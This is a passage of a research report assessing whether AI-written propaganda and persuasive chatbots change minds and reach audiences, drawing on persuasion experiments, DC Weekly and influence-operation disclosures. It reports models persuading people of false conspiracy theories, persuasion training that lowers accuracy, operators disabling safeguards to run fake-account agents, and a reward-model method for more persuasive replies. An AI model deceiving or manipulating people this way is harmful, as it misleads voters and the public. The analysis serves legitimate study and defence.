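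Investigators may never be able to tell from text alone whether an operator fine-tuned a model or just gave it good instructions. A seized server or leaked internal files could settle the question by exposing the training texts and altered weights, and so could testimony from a former employee. In CopyCop's case, investigators would check Dougan's machines for a collection of TASS articles and a model trained on them.

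## Whether more and better propaganda text changes minds

Even if investigators could identify the model behind every campaign, they would still have to find out whether the campaigns changed anyone's mind. People often confuse four quantities: how much text an operation produces, how many people it reaches, how many of them it persuades, and how many later act differently.

Suppose a fake news site publishes 1,000 articles a month. Ten thousand people read at least one, 500 of them come to believe something false, and 20 vote differently as a result. With a language model, the site might publish 3,000 articles, but the same 10,000 people might just have more to choose from. Or the model might make the articles twice as convincing, so that 1,000 people come to believe something false, although the site would still reach only 10,000.

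Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, use a similar distinction from political science: people have to receive a message before they can accept it. Most persuasion experiments pay people to read or chat, so everyone receives the message. These experiments can measure acceptance well, but not how many people would have come across the message on their own.

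### Articles and posts

Some early studies measured whether people could recognise falsehoods, which is related to persuasion but not the same. In 2023 Spitale and colleagues showed 697 people true and false tweets, some written by people and some by GPT-3. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, participants scored 0.92 out of 1 at recognising false tweets written by people and 0.89 at recognising GPT-3's, so they missed about one in twelve and one in nine respectively. People scrolling through a feed aren't looking for falsehoods and would probably miss more of both.

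Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) measured persuasion directly in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* They took six articles from covert campaigns, probably Iranian or Russian, and summed up each in one claim. One claim was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US border wall with Mexico. They then had GPT-3 write three new articles on each subject, giving it a sentence or two from the original and three unrelated propaganda articles as samples of style. In December 2021 they asked 8,221 Americans whether they agreed with the claims.

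| What respondents had read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the subject | 24.4% |
| GPT-3's articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, minus two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles from a better-written prompt | 46.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| Better-written prompt, best of three articles on each subject | 52.7% |

The last figure is probably too high. The researchers picked the best articles by looking at how respondents had answered, so some of those articles scored well only by chance, and a propagandist has to choose before seeing any results. Even without that selection, GPT-3's articles were still nearly as persuasive as real propaganda, and the model needed no fine-tuning.

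The near doubling of agreement is less alarming than it looks, because few Americans had an opinion about Saudi Arabia and the wall, and respondents answered right after reading an article that made the claim they were asked about.

### A propaganda site before and after AI

Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied a real operation, the website DC Weekly. The site, a forerunner of the CopyCop sites, posed as an American news outlet and belonged to a Russian influence network. For years it copied articles almost word for word, mostly from the Russian state broadcaster RT and the partisan American site The Gateway Pundit. On 20 September 2023 it began using GPT-3 to rewrite stories, many of them from Fox News. The researchers dated the change partly from the model's remarks, some of which the operators had left in the articles.

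Wack and colleagues analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the site adopted AI, it published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in the busier part of the earlier period. They chose that baseline because the site had slowed down in the two months before it adopted AI, and comparing with those months would have exaggerated the increase.

To measure the range of topics, the researchers used a program to estimate what share of each article belonged to each of 28 topics. They then computed the entropy of those shares, which is zero when an article covers a single topic and higher when it mixes several. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This measures how mixed each article was, not how varied the site was, so a site with one article purely about football and another purely about tax would score zero. The site also started drawing on mainstream outlets, because the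 model could add the slant their stories lacked, and this is better evidence of a wider range.

Finally, the researchers showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from before the change and ten from after. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the articles' main claims. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Readers found the site equally credible whichever period the articles came from.

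So AI increased the amount of text without making it noticeably less persuasive. The researchers couldn't rule out that the operators changed something else at the same time, such as their staff or budget. They also didn't measure whether publishing 2.4 times as many articles brought in more readers. DC Weekly's best-known success was an invented story that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users and some members of Congress repeated it. As on the CopyCop sites, the rewritten news was mainly a backdrop for such stories.

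### Training a model to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on conversations with language models, involving 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated how far they agreed with a statement, from 0 to 100, before and after chatting with a model for nine minutes on average. A model's effect is the difference in average final rating between the people it tried to persuade and a control group. An effect of nine points could therefore come from everyone moving a little, and doesn't mean that nine people in a hundred changed sides.

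The models were more persuasive in a chat than in a 200-word text, by 41 percent for GPT-4o and 52 percent for GPT-4.5. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of chatting with GPT-4o remained.

Bigger models were slightly more persuasive, with ten times as much training computation adding about 1.6 points. Giving a model personal information about the participant added less than half a point. Telling it to focus on facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive.

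The researchers also tried two ways of training for persuasion on the open-weight Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 405 billion weights. They first fine-tuned the models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, which made no clear difference. They then trained GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations with known results, as a reward model that predicts how much a reply will change the other person's mind. At each turn Llama wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the program sent the one that the reward model scored highest.

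This raised the small Llama's effect from about 6 points to about 9, which put it level with or slightly ahead of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o took roughly 50 times as much computation to train.

The first method's failure is unsurprising, since fine-tuning rewards imitation, whereas the reward model selects replies for their predicted effect on the listener.

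Hackenburg and colleagues found that the changes that made models more persuasive usually made their claims less accurate. They assessed 466,769 claims using a language model whose ratings they had checked against those of professional fact-checkers, and rated 81 percent of the claims accurate overall.

| Change | Persuasion, in points | Accurate claims, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning Llama on persuasive conversations | +0.3, possibly chance | +4.9 |
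| Selecting Llama's replies with the reward model | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| OpenAI's own retraining of GPT-4o, August 2024 to March 2025 | +3.5 | −12.5 |

Telling the March version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts cut its share of accurate claims from 78 to 62 percent. Persuasion depended mostly on how many checkable claims a model made, and a model that has to produce 25 of them in nine minutes may run short of true ones. When the researchers told the large Llama to make information up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive, so false claims don't seem to be what persuades people.

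These experiments are more relevant to open release than studies of articles are. People and GPT-3 could both already write persuasive articles in 2021, so a new open model adds little there. But before language models, holding thousands of nine-minute arguments at once required hiring thousands of people. A model with 8 billion weights can run on a laptop, where no provider would notice it being used all day to argue with strangers about immigration.

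However, the method doesn't require access to a model's weights. The researchers also used it on hosted models, though it helped those less. The small Llama also depended on a reward model that was itself a fine-tuned GPT-4o, trained through OpenAI's service. An operator who wanted to avoid OpenAI would have to build the reward model from an open one, which seems feasible because the best open models are now better than the GPT-4o of 2024.

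Tens of thousands of conversations with ratings from before and after each one would probably be harder to get. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues published their next study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), they withheld all but 24 transcripts, partly because someone could use transcripts labelled with their results to train persuasive models.

### Talking people into conspiracy theories

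Earlier work had found that chatbots could talk people out of conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether chatbots could also talk people into them. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with a model instructed to argue either for or against it. A fact-checking program rated 91 percent of the theories false. The table shows the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

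| Model | After arguing for the theory | After arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards trained away | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |

On average, the truth had no consistent advantage. Removing GPT-4o's safeguards made little difference, because the ordinary version already argued for the theory in 97 percent of conversations. The exception was GPT-5.2, which usually refused or argued against a theory when told to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points. An uncensored model would therefore be much more useful to a propagandist than GPT-5.2, but little more useful than GPT-4o.

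Instructing the model to be accurate cut the effect of promoting a theory by about two-thirds. Some of this reduction came from the model arguing against the theory once it started listing facts. When it did promote the theory, it could still mislead people with true statements. The safeguard is a single sentence in the prompt, so an operator who controls the prompt can leave it out.

Corrections worked very well. After GPT-4o had promoted a theory, participants had a second conversation in which the model rebutted its own false claims, and they ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. But they got the correction immediately, and it addressed the exact claims they had heard. People misled by a covert chatbot won't get a correction like that. Because the researchers corrected everyone, they also couldn't measure how long the false beliefs would have lasted.

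Changes in belief didn't always lead to matching changes in behaviour. In the last experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. When the models argued against a theory, the share of people willing to post in support of it fell by 23.9 percentage points. When Claude, Grok or Gemini argued for one, that share rose by at most 8.8 points, and even this rise could be due to chance. The posts were hypothetical, but the result suggests that people are more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately find plausible.

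### Stronger persuaders, and how long the effects last

Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that hosted models beat elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points and professional fundraisers by 5.9. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that recent models changed political attitudes more than standard campaign advertisements did.

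The models' advantage over people came from speed. When limited to human typing speed and message length, the models made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and only tied with debaters who had trained against them. Participants could barely tell which persuaders were making false claims.

The last experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, those who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21 pence more, and those who had talked to a professional fundraiser gave 7 pence more.

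In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither Claude nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation. A single conversation shortly before an election could therefore matter more than the same conversation a year earlier. Nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations would keep the effect going.

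### How far real operations reach

Investigators often describe an operation's reach with the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised in 2020 for the Brookings Institution, before he joined OpenAI.

| Category | How far the material has spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, with no sign of spread beyond the operation |
| 2 | Several platforms without such spread, or one platform with it |
| 3 | Several platforms, with some spread to real audiences |
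| 4 | Into mainstream media |
| 5 | To celebrities or politicians who amplify it |
| 6 | Far enough to cause a policy response or a risk of violence |

Most operations that used AI have scored low. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) reported that none of the first five cases OpenAI published scored above 2. OpenAI later put a Chinese campaign that spread false claims about a ChatGPT data leak in Category 1 because most of its posts got little or no response. It put the International Burke Institute, the fake group of experts, at the lower end of Category 3. The institute's posts got few views, though related Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

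Then, in October 2026, OpenAI rated two operations 4 and 5, the first it had considered high-impact, as Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*. They were the Russian operation with a fake research centre in Latin America and the Iranian one that placed articles in real publications. Both relied on people or outlets that already had some credibility, so they didn't have to build an audience from nothing. AI helped with the writing and the forgeries, but it's hard to say how much it added to their reach.

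The scale records where material has spread, not how many people saw it or believed it. A false story that a senator mentions once could reach Category 5 and persuade hardly anyone. The ratings also leave out undiscovered operations.

Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill at Clemson University, two of the researchers who studied DC Weekly, made a more precise measurement. In the interview *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), they told Dean Jackson that they had tracked 11 false stories about Zelensky from Storm-1516, another name for CopyCop. Many of the stories contained a distinctive word. For example, almost nobody on X mentioned Cartier and Zelensky together before the operation claimed that Zelensky's wife had spent a fortune on Cartier jewellery, so the researchers could count the posts that did so afterwards. On average, each story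 accounted for about 8 percent of all posts about Zelensky in its first week.

The invented story got a lot of attention, but this method counts posts mocking it the same as posts from people who believe it, so it measures reach rather than persuasion. Linvill argues that the operators mainly want to change what people talk about, because politicians may take the conversation for public opinion. The operators got that attention by using social media influencers with their own followers, and cheap text can't replace those influencers.

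### Whether AI can get round the bottleneck

These cases mostly support Simon and Altay's argument that operators lack readers rather than text. Nimmo told KQED much the same in 2024, though he warned that operations which have failed for years can suddenly reach a large audience. But the argument depends on models only writing text, and newer systems can also run accounts and hold conversations.

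Frenkel, Tan and Volz (*Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*, 2026) reported in The New York Times that operators in Iran, China and Israel had built software agents on Chinese open-weight models. Hundreds of these agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and posted about politics with little human involvement. In most cases, the operators had turned off safeguards that would normally have prevented this. American officials and security researchers described the campaigns as crude.

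This is probably the best evidence that open weights help with distribution as well as writing. A model can do much of the work of creating accounts and keeping them active, but new accounts with no followers have no readers. They would be more useful for replying to people who have readers, or for making a view look popular. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* points to a well-established finding that people are more likely to believe a claim they have heard repeatedly. A model can reword one claim a thousand times, so the repetition looks like many people agreeing.

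Models persuade best in conversation, but private chats need willing participants. In the 2026 study, a typical political conversation lasted 14 minutes and moved the average rating by 12.9 points. At that rate, moving the national average by one point in a country of 50 million adults would take conversations with 1/12.9 of them, or about 3.9 million people. The effect shrank to 1.9 points after five to ten months, so a one-point change that lasted that long would take conversations with about 26 million people.

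One person working full time would need roughly 450 years to hold 3.9 million such conversations. A model removes the need for that labor, but the operator still has to find 3.9 million people who will discuss politics with a stranger for 14 minutes without being paid. Chen and colleagues concluded in 2025 that ordinary campaigning was much easier to scale, and that chatbots probably didn't yet pose a substantial threat to democracies, though the risk would grow as more people used them.

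In a local election with 5,000 voters, however, about 390 conversations would move the average by a point. A small number would also be enough to influence a party branch choosing a candidate, or to set a few hundred activists against one another. The bottleneck argument is weakest in these cases, which are also the least likely to attract investigators.

Operators can also reach people through chatbots that already have users. Mike Adams's readers come to his chatbot, Enoch, although many of them presumably agree with it already. Mainstream chatbots have a far larger audience. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a fake video accused the Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from the video, which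 had links to Russia. If a chatbot relies on what it finds online, an operator could increase their reach by publishing more articles, because the chatbot might repeat the claims to people who would never visit the operator's site.

### What researchers could measure in the field

Readership is the simplest thing left to measure. Investigators who obtain a propaganda site's traffic records could check whether its readership grew along with its output. If DC Weekly published 2.4 times as many articles and its readership stayed flat, that would be strong evidence that something other than the supply of text limits propaganda's reach. If readership doubled, text was scarcer than Simon and Altay think.

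Platforms could count how many real users reply to accounts run by chatbots and how long they keep talking, and could publish these figures without revealing anyone's messages. If most people leave after one message, the large persuasive effects in the experiments will rarely occur outside them.

Persuasion in the field is much harder to measure, because most people never see any given campaign. Suppose people's ratings on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 30 points. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a one-point effect, a study would need about 14,000 people who had seen the campaign and 14,000 who hadn't. If only one person in ten in the first group had seen it, the average effect would shrink to a tenth of a point, and each group would need about 1.4 million people.

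Researchers therefore need to start with people the campaign would certainly reach. When a platform discovers a network, it usually needs time to confirm the finding and remove the accounts. During that time, it could hide the network's posts from a randomly chosen half of the users who were about to see them. Independent researchers would survey both halves after a week and again after six months, and ask whether they had voted, donated or signed anything. The other half would see posts that the platform already suspected were propaganda, but without the experiment everyone would have seen them.
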